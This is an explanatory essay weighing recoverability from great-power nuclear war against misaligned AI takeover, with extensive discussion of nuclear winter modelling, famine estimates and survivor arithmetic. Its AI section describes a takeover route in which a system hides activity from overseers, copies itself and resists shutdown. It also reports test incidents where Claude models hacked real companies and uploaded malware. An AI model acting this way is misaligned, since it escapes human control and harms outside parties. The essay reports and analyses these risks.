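# Great-power nuclear war and misaligned AI takeover: which could humanity recover from?

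## The two outcomes and how their severity can be compared

Great-power nuclear war and a takeover of the world by misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on many lists of the worst things that could happen this century, and either could kill billions of people. Many writers think the takeover would be the graver danger even if the war were more likely, because they believe humanity could recover from the war but not from the takeover. Their argument draws on climate science, history, computer security and moral philosophy, and a reader can accept some parts of it and reject others.

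### Nuclear war by scale

In a great-power nuclear war, major nuclear states use hundreds or thousands of warheads against each other. No such war has happened, so researchers studying its consequences must first assume how many warheads explode and where. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study the US Congress requested from the country's main scientific advisory body, gives climate modellers four sets of starting assumptions.

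| Warheads | Who fights | In or next to cities | Elsewhere | Yield of each warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | United States and Russia | 400 | 1,600 | 100 kilotons to 1 megaton |
| 400 | United States and China | 180 | 220 | 100 kilotons to 1 megaton |
| 150 | India and Pakistan | 20 | 130 | 20 kilotons |
| 1 | One state, to "demonstrate resolve" | 0 | 1 | 20 kilotons |

A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons. Only the wars of 2,000 and 400 warheads are great-power nuclear wars, but the smaller cases matter because a limited exchange could grow into a large one.

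The study's committee assumed that each country would use about half of its weapons, because some would be in maintenance or reserve when the war began and because the fighting would probably escalate in steps, at any of which one side might stop. For the largest war, the committee started from the New START treaty, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the National Academies. It took half of the combined total, roughly 1,500, and added 500 shorter-range weapons that the two countries might use first in a regional fight. The 400-warhead war starts from China using about half of its 500 or so warheads and the United States responding with the same number. The 150-warhead war starts from India and Pakistan using about half of their stockpiles.

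Warhead counts are only a rough guide to the harm, because the soot that could darken the sky comes mainly from burning cities. The committee placed most of its targets outside cities, assuming that armies would aim first at each other's weapons. The two larger wars have nearly the same total yield in or beside cities, about 88 megatons in the 2,000-warhead war and about 84 megatons in the 400-warhead war, because the 400-warhead war has a higher proportion of city targets and uses bigger bombs on them.

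The National Academies committee gave no probability for any of the scenarios, and it said the real number of warheads might be more than double its figure or less than half. It left out radioactive fallout, a three-way war among the United States, Russia and China, and future growth in arsenals. Leaving out growth may soon matter. As New START neared its end, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that he thought stockpiles were most likely to grow. The treaty expired in February 2026, and China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Arsenals are still far smaller than they were during the Cold War, when a 1985 American study assumed a war in which 25,100 weapons exploded.

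### AI takeover, and accidents that humans can contain

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems gain decisive control over the world against the will of humans, who can no longer correct or remove them. Many writers picture these systems as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work. Opinions differ on how capable the systems would need to be. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found that some authors require greater-than-human intelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine.

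The takeover might be quick or slow. In a quick takeover, a system hides what it is doing from its overseers, copies itself onto computers they do not control, and gains control of enough infrastructure to resist being shut down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a slow route, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and adds that people might release highly autonomous systems on purpose. The slow route becomes a takeover when people want control back and cannot get it.

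Policy documents more often speak of "loss of control", which is much broader than takeover. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where humans could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from cases where they could not regain it at all. Only the second kind is a takeover. The recoverable cases can still be horrifying, because governments might have to shut down networks, factories and power grids to stop a hostile system that had spread. The most drastic measures Gruetzemacher discusses would do catastrophic damage to society in order to prevent something worse. Irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. Gruetzemacher expects the results to range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity, and to last indefinitely. The immediate harm an event does is therefore a separate question from how long its effects last.

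Stix and colleagues classify loss-of-control scenarios by severity, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" is trouble that people can contain fairly easily, while "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained. They reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. A takeover that left people alive but powerless is hard to place in this scheme because it would be as persistent as extinction but less severe.

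Accidents at the mild end have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that in one case a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic did not find one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August. But the company could still search its records (roughly 481 million transcripts in the widest sweep), identify the break-ins and notify everyone affected, which nobody would be able to do after a takeover.

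### Collapse, recovery and permanent loss

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists others, including a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Whether an AI takeover qualifies depends on what the AI systems would do with the world afterwards. Greaves notes that the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if those beings shared the intelligence and sentience that make human lives valuable.

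Collapse means the loss of industrial civilization across most or all of the world, with survivors. A war that ended industrial life in North America, Europe and Asia would be a collapse even if New Zealand and Chile kept their power stations running. With those stations running, however, humanity would start rebuilding from a far better position than if every power station had stopped.

To recover, survivors or their descendants must regain industrial civilization and a future about as good as the one that was possible before. If they rebuild the cities and laboratories but then live under a permanent tyranny, they have not recovered.

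Permanence is the probability that humanity never recovers from the loss, given that the event happens. A long delay before recovery does not count as permanent. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez, who has studied how societies might rebuild after a collapse, gave a best guess that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. That is short compared with the hundreds of millions of years that may lie ahead. What Rodriguez calls indirect extinction is harder to classify. In this scenario, the survivors live for thousands of years without regaining modern technology, and then an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. It makes sense to attribute this permanent loss to the war, even though the war did not kill these people, because it deprived them of technology that might have saved them.

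Lock-in happens when a set of values or a regime becomes so well protected that it lasts for a very long time, perhaps for good. Nobody can be sure of a lock-in when it begins. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship, established with the help of AI, that looks permanent shortly after it takes power but may prove short-lived. If "existential catastrophe" covered only losses that turn out to be permanent, nobody living under the regime could know whether one had occurred. Greaves leans instead toward a definition based on expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. Permanence should likewise be treated as a probability, because people have to judge a danger before they know how long its effects will last.

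### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument for caring so much about permanence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two gaps is larger. He thought most people would choose the gap between peace and the war that kills 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He believed the second gap is "very much greater".

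The reason is that humanity's future could be very long. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit compared this possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed (just over 0.4 seconds, if civilization is five thousand years old and the whole history lasts a billion years). A war that kills 99% of today's population leaves about 80 million people, from whom every later generation could descend, but if those 80 million die too, none of those generations will exist.

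Parfit expected two very different groups to give extinction great weight. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in the mere sum and care about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress toward a just world community. They would agree because extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would come in future centuries. Other moral theories give extinction much less weight.

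Parfit's comparison works only if the surviving 1% can rebuild, because if they never recovered, nearly as much would be lost as if everyone had died. Parfit was also writing about death, and a takeover might leave many people alive. Applying the argument to AI therefore requires a further premise, that a takeover would deprive humanity of its future just as the war that kills everyone would.

### The three factors and the five premises

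Parfit compared outcomes as if each had already happened. Someone deciding which danger deserves more worry also needs to know how likely each one is. A danger's long-run severity therefore depends on its probability, its permanence and the share of value lost. Probability is the chance that the event happens within some period, such as this century. The share of value lost is the fraction of the future's expected value that disappears if the loss is permanent. For extinction this share is 1, because Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as whatever an immediate and painless extinction would take away. For a lasting but mild tyranny it might be well below 1.

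Multiplying the three factors gives the expected long-run loss, so a low value for one can offset a high value for another. If a war was certain to happen and humanity was certain to recover from it, the expected long-run loss would be zero. The war could still kill billions of people, but the three factors don't include those deaths.

The view that takeover is the worse danger rests on five premises:

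1. A great-power nuclear war would leave survivors.
2. The survivors or their descendants would probably recover.
3. Humans would not undo an AI takeover.
4. A permanent loss is far worse than a temporary one.
5. War is not likely enough, compared with takeover, to make up the difference.

Survival and recovery are separate claims, though writers often defend them together. Ord kept the existential risk from nuclear war low partly because, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. That judgement may not hold if arsenals grow. According to Rodriguez, a single group of around 300 people could be enough to rebuild the species. But even if much of the world's industry survived, premise 2 would fail if the winner of a war used its victory to lock in a tyranny.

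Premise 3 has the least direct evidence. Nobody has observed a takeover, and incidents that people contained provide little evidence about one they could not contain.

The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a takeover would destroy a large share of the future's value. A takeover could be permanent without destroying most of that value if the AI systems treated people well or had rich lives of their own. If the share lost is smaller, the argument is proportionally weaker.

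## Nuclear winter: how much soot, how much cold, how much famine

How many people would survive a great-power nuclear war depends largely on how the climate changes afterwards. Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the target areas. A nuclear winter, meaning years of cold and darkness after burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, could starve far more people in countries that no warhead hit. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, in its largest war scenario, 360 million people would die directly and more than five billion would be without food at the end of the second year. Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have argued that severe climate effects are unlikely.

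The famine estimate depends on a long chain of causes. Warheads set cities on fire, the fires turn buildings and their contents into soot, and some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. The ground cools, harvests fail, and people starve if they cannot get food elsewhere. The National Academies committee found that each step adds to the uncertainty. It considered the climate physics relatively well understood, and the fires and human behaviour much less so. The committee ran no models and did not estimate a death toll for any of its four war scenarios.

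Most of the modern climate and famine modelling comes from one group of collaborators, including Alan Robock and Lili Xia at Rutgers University and Brian Toon and Joshua Coupe at the University of Colorado. Their best-known critics work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Jon Reisner led a 2018 study of a regional nuclear war. A 2020 study by Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other laboratory that designs American warheads, gives some support to each side.

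### Warheads and fires

The largest case in the Rutgers–Colorado work has 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes, of soot in the upper atmosphere. In that case, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode on urban targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and Britain. That is more than the roughly 4,000 warheads that Robock and colleagues count as deployed worldwide. In the largest National Academies war, 400 warheads explode in or next to cities, with a combined yield of 88 megatons, a fifth of the 440 megatons in the Rutgers–Colorado case. The National Academies committee considered it more likely that countries would fire half of their weapons than all of them, as some earlier analyses had assumed.

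The five-billion figure comes from a modeled war that burns far more of the world's cities than the committee's baseline does, although Robock and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, and other wars could produce the same amount of soot. By the number and size of the warheads that hit cities, the baseline looks more like the Rutgers–Colorado cases with 250 to 500 warheads of 100 kilotons, which produce 37 to 47 Tg of soot. The comparison is rough because those cases are wars between India and Pakistan, whose cities are denser than most American or Russian ones.

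A nuclear explosion over a city does not always start a firestorm. The flash ignites material kilometres away, then the blast wave puts out some flames and starts others in the wreckage. If enough fires merge, they form a single column of rising air that pulls wind inward from all sides. The resulting firestorm stays in one place and burns nearly all the fuel inside it. Otherwise, the fires may become a conflagration, a moving front that the wind drives until the fuel runs out. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, and the National Academies committee lists less fuel, more firebreaks, and hills that shielded part of the city from the flash as the likely reasons.

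Nobody knows how well these two cases predict a modern one. Building materials have changed since 1945, and the committee found little research on how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or on what firefighters could do if the water mains were broken.

### Fuel and soot

In simplified form, the committee's formula for the soot from a fire is

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned.

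Because the four quantities multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them makes a tenfold error in the soot.

The strongest disagreement is about how much fuel cities contain. In 2007 Toon and colleagues used a figure of 11 tonnes of burnable material per city resident, which makes fuel proportional to population density. For an American city of 1,500 people per square kilometre, this gives about 16 kilograms per square metre, which agrees well with the 14 to 21 found in an inventory of American cities. For a South Asian district ten times as dense, it gives about 165 kilograms per square metre.

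The surveys collected by the National Academies committee make the higher number look doubtful. In Kanpur, in northern India, researchers in the 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor in homes and 19 in offices. To reach 165 kilograms per square metre of ground, a district of such homes would have to average more than five storeys across its whole area, streets included, unless vehicles, shops and fuel depots made up the difference. A study found that fuel per person within Washington, D.C. ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes, depending on land use.

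Reisner's group assumed only about 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, arguing that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete and would not burn as Hiroshima and Hamburg did. Wagman and colleagues tried both ends of the range. With 10 kilograms, the smoke stayed in the lower and middle part of the atmosphere, where the weather removed it before it could affect the global climate. With 160 kilograms, much more smoke rose high enough to last. More fuel therefore produces more soot and also a hotter fire, which carries the soot higher.

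The last quantity in the formula, the soot from each kilogram of fuel, is also poorly known for cities. Smoke contains black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly, mixed with paler organic particles. Their proportions affect how much light the smoke blocks and how long it stays in the atmosphere. The committee called the measurements for both kinds of particle highly uncertain.

### How high the soot rises

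Particles that take up water last about a week in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, before rain or contact with the ground removes them. In the stratosphere above it, where it almost never rains, particles last from one to several years. Black soot that gets close to the boundary between the two layers can climb further because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from the 2019–20 Australian wildfires rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometres within about three months.

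Smoke from a burning city might not rise as high as the base of the stratosphere. The few wartime observations are poor. The best estimate is that the plume from the 1943 Hamburg firestorm reached 9 to 12 kilometres, roughly where the stratosphere begins over northern Europe. According to the National Academies, plumes in models consistently rise higher over larger and more intense fires, and less high in strong winds, which mix cool air into the column. Smoke also rises higher from a fire burning across a broad area than from a narrow front of the same total size.

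Moisture can lift a smoke plume higher, but it can also wash the soot out. As the plume rises and cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which can add several kilometres to the plume's height. Wagman's simulated plumes were much lower in dry air, and Redfern and colleagues and Tarshish and Romps also found in separate simulations that moisture matters a great deal. But the condensed water can also fall as rain and remove soot while the plume is still rising. How much it removes depends on the shape of the soot particles and on whether organic coatings help them take up water. The National Academies committee called this rain-out a major unknown.

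Reisner's group modelled the fire and the plume together and found that little soot reached the stratosphere. In one later run, the group raised the fuel load to 726 kilograms per square metre, far more than anyone has measured across a city. A firestorm formed with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. The Rutgers–Colorado climate runs begin with the soot already in the upper troposphere, so they cannot test whether it would rise that high. The committee asked modellers to try a range of starting heights for the soot instead of relying on a single assumed one.

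The Rutgers–Colorado results imply that each kiloton exploded on cities puts about 0.00215 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, nearly 70 times the roughly 0.0000315 Tg implied by the Los Alamos results. At the Los Alamos rate, the 88 megatons exploded on or beside cities in the largest National Academies war would send up only a few teragrams. The Rutgers–Colorado rate cannot be multiplied by 88 megatons, because soot per kiloton falls as wars get bigger. In the Rutgers–Colorado cases, it drops from 0.0033 Tg for 100 small bombs to 0.00034 Tg for 4,400 larger ones, presumably because the extra explosive power burns less crowded districts.

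Large wildfires are one of the few real-world tests of nuclear winter models. The thunderclouds that form above them supply up to a quarter of the black carbon and organic particles in the lower stratosphere. The engineering podcast Fire Science Show (2026) discussed satellite observations of these fires, including a small but measurable global cooling, as such a test. The observations make it hard to maintain that smoke from intense fires always stays low. But they don't show how much fuel there is to burn in Moscow or Shanghai, and forests burn differently from apartment blocks. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes published estimates of how well modern cities would burn as ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

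### Darkness and cold

Researchers disagree less about what happens once the soot is in the stratosphere. American and Soviet scientists first described nuclear winter in 1983, using primitive models. One Soviet model divided the atmosphere into two layers and simulated 400 days. In 2007 Robock and colleagues simulated ten years using a climate model with 23 atmospheric layers and a full ocean. They found that sunlight would heat the soot and keep it aloft much longer than earlier work had assumed.

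In the 2007 model, 5 Tg of soot, roughly the amount expected from 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities, cooled the world by more than 1°C on average. The National Academies cites a fall of up to 1.8°C and 8% less rain and snow for a small nuclear exchange. With 150 Tg, temperatures stayed below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere even in summer, and the effects lasted more than a decade. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues repeated the 150 Tg case with a more detailed model, in which the smoke cleared faster than in the 2007 model but the surface cooled more in the first few years. The cold would set in within weeks and be at its worst two to three years after the war.

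Robock and colleagues cite Wagman's Livermore simulations among several that found very similar results for the 5 Tg war. So scientists on both sides of the dispute can get similar cooling when they start with similar amounts of soot. But this agreement is less reassuring than the number of papers suggests because, as Jehn points out, a few researchers produced most of the literature and many studies reuse the same climate data.

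Soot would also heat the stratosphere and destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground once the smoke began to thin. In the worst cases, the light available to marine plants would fall by as much as half. The sea surface would cool quickly but take decades to warm again, and parts of the ocean might stay in a new state for hundreds of years. In the first years after the war, sea ice would spread into shipping lanes such as the Yellow Sea, when countries most needed to import food. Most simulations end after 15 to 20 years, so estimates of later effects are little more than guesses.

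### Harvests and hunger

Even 5 Tg of soot would cut the harvest of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record, according to several crop models that Jägermeyr and colleagues ran in 2020. Food reserves and trade could absorb most of the loss in the first year. By the fifth year, maize and wheat supplies would be down 13% worldwide and more than 20% in 71 countries with a total of 1.3 billion people.

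In 2022, Xia and colleagues extended this approach to the whole food supply, producing the famous famine figures. For six amounts of soot, they used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce, then calculated how many people that food would support after stored supplies ran out. Robock and colleagues reprint the results.

| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 | Share of population |
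|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1,426 million | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2,081 million | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2,512 million | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5,341 million | 80% |

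The shares are of the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion people; 2010 was the latest year with complete data. The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and only the 150 Tg case is a great-power nuclear war.

News reports and later papers have often mixed up these scenarios. Common Dreams (2022) reported that an India–Pakistan war would cut the world's calorie production by 7% and possibly cause two billion deaths. The 7% fall is for the 5 Tg case, in which 255 million people lack food, while two billion deaths would require at least 37 Tg of soot. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also gives more than two billion deaths for an India–Pakistan war and leaves out the smaller cases. In the 150 Tg war, calorie production falls by about 90%.

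The famine figures depend heavily on what Xia and colleagues assumed people would do:

- International trade in food stops completely.
- Half of the crops that would normally feed livestock go to people, and the other half still goes to animals.
- Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum needed for regular physical activity, and gives everyone else nothing.
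- Farmers do not switch to hardier crops, build greenhouses or produce new kinds of food.

The trade assumption matters most for countries that import much of their food. Under it, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand would keep the food they now export and could feed their present populations even in the 150 Tg case. The United States, Russia and China would each lose more than 90% of their people to starvation. If people also ate all the food that households now throw away, the number without food would fall only from 5.34 to 5.08 billion.

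Sharing food more equally would matter a great deal in the smaller wars. Xia and colleagues calculated how much food would be available if the whole world shared it equally, people ate all the livestock feed fit for humans, and households wasted nothing. Each person would get about 2,380 kilocalories per day with 47 Tg of soot, well above the minimum, but only about 1,080 with 150 Tg, less than an average body uses at rest. A straight line between those two points crosses the minimum at about 84 Tg. With less soot than that, the world would still produce enough food in the second year, and people would starve because it did not reach them. Equal sharing would leave everyone short if there were more soot, and the world would need other sources of food.

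The estimates are too low because the study left out ultraviolet damage, radioactive contamination, and shortages of fuel, seeds, fertilizer and machine parts. Jehn cites a separate estimate that losing fertilizer, pesticides and other supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. Famine would also continue after the second year. Robock and colleagues expect people with no food to attack those who still had some, and expect fleets of hungry refugees to head south. Fish would not make up for the lost crops, because in a 150 Tg winter the world's catch would fall by about 30%, and heavier fishing of already depleted stocks could eventually bring the drop to 70%.

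The National Academies study also omits radioactive fallout, because Congress asked only about other effects on the atmosphere. Robock and colleagues have not modelled fallout, but they think it would do most of its harm near the targets and kill far fewer people than hunger would.

### Resilient foods

The Xia study's most pessimistic assumption is probably that farmers and governments barely adapt. One way to adapt would be to produce resilient foods, which people could still make in large quantities if ordinary farming failed. Some are familiar crops moved to places where the new climate suits them, or grown in simple greenhouses. Others, such as seaweed, need little farmland, and protein from microbes grown in industrial tanks needs none. Much of the research on these foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit whose staff contributed to Jehn's paper.

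In 2024, Rivers and colleagues modelled a nuclear winter with continued trade and very rapid adaptation, and concluded that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* worked out balanced diets for a 150 Tg winter, though its conclusions depend on how much industry, energy and trade would survive the war. Some countries might be able to feed themselves without trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* explored which hardy crops could feed New Zealand if it lost all foreign trade.

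Almost all of this evidence is theoretical. Crop models have not been calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter, so nobody can be confident how wheat or potatoes would grow in it. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are growing plants in chambers that imitate the expected conditions. In February 2026 the trials were unfinished, and Jehn expected them to supply only a first data point. Pilot trials in open fields have only been proposed. Companies already make protein from microbes, but increasing output enough to feed countries within months, while trade collapsed, would be much harder.

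The world's food stocks would last about nine months by one estimate, and only a few months according to Robock and colleagues. They doubt that farmers could change crops that quickly without the right seeds, fertilizer, labour and knowledge. Jehn is more hopeful about the technology and sees no physical barrier to feeding humanity, but worries that frightened governments might ban food exports one after another until trade stopped. Export bans spread in a similar way, on a much smaller scale, during the rice crisis of 2007–08. Researchers have hardly begun to study how countries could keep trading after a nuclear war.

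Newer papers mostly point to further difficulties. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues found in 2025 that even smaller nuclear wars would severely disrupt the food trade, which weakens the assumption that trade would continue. Asal and colleagues suggested the same year that people in low-income countries could remain malnourished without trade and substantial aid, even if resilient foods existed elsewhere. Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues found in 2026 that frost would reach deep enough into the ground to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. However, Blouin and colleagues calculated in 2025 that moving crops to suitable regions could make up a substantial part of the lost harvest.

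Resilient foods could therefore prevent most of the deaths in a famine that would otherwise kill billions, but only if governments prepare and cooperate. No government should count on them yet. After a large war between the United States and Russia, it also seems optimistic to expect the best-equipped industrial countries to lead the effort, since many of their factories and ports would be in ruins.

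### The interests behind the science

Because the physics leaves so much room for judgement, each side has accused the other of letting politics guide its assumptions. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the historian Andrew Ross argues that the laboratories that design warheads have an institutional reason to prefer mild estimates. He reasons that they would benefit from a strategy that kept a first strike credible. A severe nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal for the attacker, which Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction". Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not collaborate with university researchers, though the laboratories have far more money and computing power.

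The Rutgers–Colorado scientists have commitments too. They openly campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, and Robock spoke at the United Nations negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning them. Robock and colleagues credit their field with helping to end the Cold War arms race. They also say they had trouble getting American government agencies to fund the work before Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, gave them a large grant. They hope fear of nuclear winter will prevent war, which gives them a reason to prefer severe estimates. The National Academies study is not wholly independent either, because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees both weapons laboratories, funded it.

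These interests are not evidence of how much fuel a city contains, but they make it more important that outsiders can check the work. Jehn reports that the data and code behind the Los Alamos results are not easily available, so independent researchers cannot reproduce the calculations. Critics of the Rutgers–Colorado group mainly object that its assumptions about fuel and smoke are pessimistic, but anyone can replace those assumptions with different ones. Until other teams have run both sets of assumptions through several fire and climate models, it would be unwise to treat either a 150 Tg winter or a negligible one as the expected result of a great-power nuclear war.

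The National Academies committee recommended an organized comparison in which different teams simulate the same war with different models. Climate scientists have used such comparisons for decades to find out which results depend on the quirks of a single model. Nobody had set one up for nuclear winter by February 2026.

The next major assessment will come from the United Nations Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which the General Assembly created in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. The panel's report is due by September 2027 and will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. It will cover physical and social effects at local, regional and planetary scales. Jehn's paper began as an invited contribution to the panel's work. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War*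 (2026), a collection of papers from a June workshop in Stockholm, appeared in November while the panel was still working.

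## Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

Few people would need to survive a great-power nuclear war for humanity to continue. Even in the 150 Tg famine, about a billion people would still have food. Rodriguez puts the smallest group with enough genetic variety to continue the species at 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A group smaller than Rodriguez's range might survive too, though inbreeding would make its members less healthy.

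Many people who have studied the question share Ord's view that no known scientific pathway leads from current arsenals to extinction. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, complained that people sometimes carelessly call nuclear war an existential risk. But there could be a pathway that no one has identified, so how much to trust the low estimates depends largely on the reasoning behind them.

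### How survivors could hold out

A war would damage some regions much more than others. According to Rodriguez, temperatures in models of a war between the United States and Russia fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. People might still be able to farm in parts of South America and central Africa, as well as in Australia and New Zealand.

Fallout would be uneven too. A 1983 study found that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal radiation over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez estimates that American and Russian arsenals now total about 2,500 megatons and scales the area down to 7.5%. That area could still hold an enormous number of people, since 95% of humanity lives on a tenth of the land. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one, and Chernobyl contaminated an area about 2% of Australia's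 size. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that fallout becomes less dangerous with time, so much of the land that is lethal in the first week would not be lethal a year later.

The dead would leave food, fuel, tools and medicine behind. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies last the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. With billions of survivors it would last several months to a year, and most people would then starve or die fighting over what was left. With 800,000 survivors, the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, even if the war destroyed 55% of them. In practice most would spoil sooner. For example, Rodriguez assumed petrol keeps for five years, but a reader replied that it goes bad in three to six months.

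Survivors would need time to learn how to feed themselves. More than 100 members of the Franklin Expedition were strong and well equipped, but they slowly died in the Arctic, where the local Inuit lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez takes such cases seriously but thinks survivors of a collapse would be better off than the explorers, because between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming and books would survive. Rodriguez searched a best-selling survival handbook for the knowledge that could have saved several lost expeditions, and found almost all of it.

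### The arithmetic of separate groups

The worst of Rodriguez's three cases is a war that kills 99.99% of humanity and leaves about 800,000 people alive. That death toll is much higher than any of the famine models predict, and Rodriguez imagines the combatants using biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

Suppose the survivors form *n* groups of equal size, each with the same probability *p* of dying out. If each group's survival is independent of the others', the probability that all of them die out is *pⁿ*, which depends heavily on both *p* and *n*.

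| People in each group | Number of groups | Extinction risk if *p* is 80% | If *p* is 90% | If *p* is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 4,600 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 17% | 43% | 92% |

Small groups look safer in the table only because *p* is the same in every row. A group of 1,000 would be more likely to die out than a group of 100,000. Rodriguez would put *p* at no more than 90% for groups of 10,000, which gives an extinction risk of at most 1 in 4,600, and at no more than 80% for groups of 100,000, which gives a risk of at most 17%.

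Survivors might instead scatter into 80,000 bands of ten, each too small to last alone. On average, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw people together, and bands could signal to each other by lighting fires on hilltops or repairing radios. Rodriguez therefore expects many bands to merge within a generation, unless fear of disease or violence keeps them apart for that long.

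The calculation is weak because it assumes that the groups' fates are independent. All of them would face the same nuclear winter, and they might all have fled to one habitable region, where a single drought or epidemic could reach everyone. David Denkenberger, the director of ALLFED, pointed out that survivors in the tropics might also lack suitable seeds. Some crops could probably grow there during a nuclear winter, but farmers now generally plant them far away, so survivors might be unable to get the seeds without long-distance cooperation. If there were a 5% chance that some common cause would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were.

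Rodriguez judged extinction "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% of people died. (One sentence in the essay says "fairly likely", which Shulman identified as an apparent slip.) Rodriguez's best guess was that the risk would pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors. Wiblin and Harris picture 80,000 survivors living in groups of about 5,000. With 16 such groups, extinction would be more likely than not if each had at least a 96% chance of dying out.

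Rodriguez also expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the initial 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades, which leaves less room for error than the starting figure suggests. Rodriguez describes the work as a first step, having spent only about an hour researching whether scattered groups would find each other and another hour on natural shocks.

The case for survival is much stronger in a war that kills 90% of humanity and leaves 800 million people. Rodriguez called extinction "very unlikely" in that case. One commenter took this to mean a risk of 1% to 10% and thought even 1% was too high. The world had about 800 million people in 1750, and farmers now know how to grow far more on the same land, so the commenter doubted that a temporary winter could kill everyone. Denkenberger does not expect extinction either, but considers its probability too large to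 neglect.

All of these judgements are about direct extinction, meaning extinction within roughly a generation of the collapse. They support the premise that a war would leave survivors, but they leave out indirect extinction, so they don't show that the survivors' descendants would be safe.

### A climate scientist's guess

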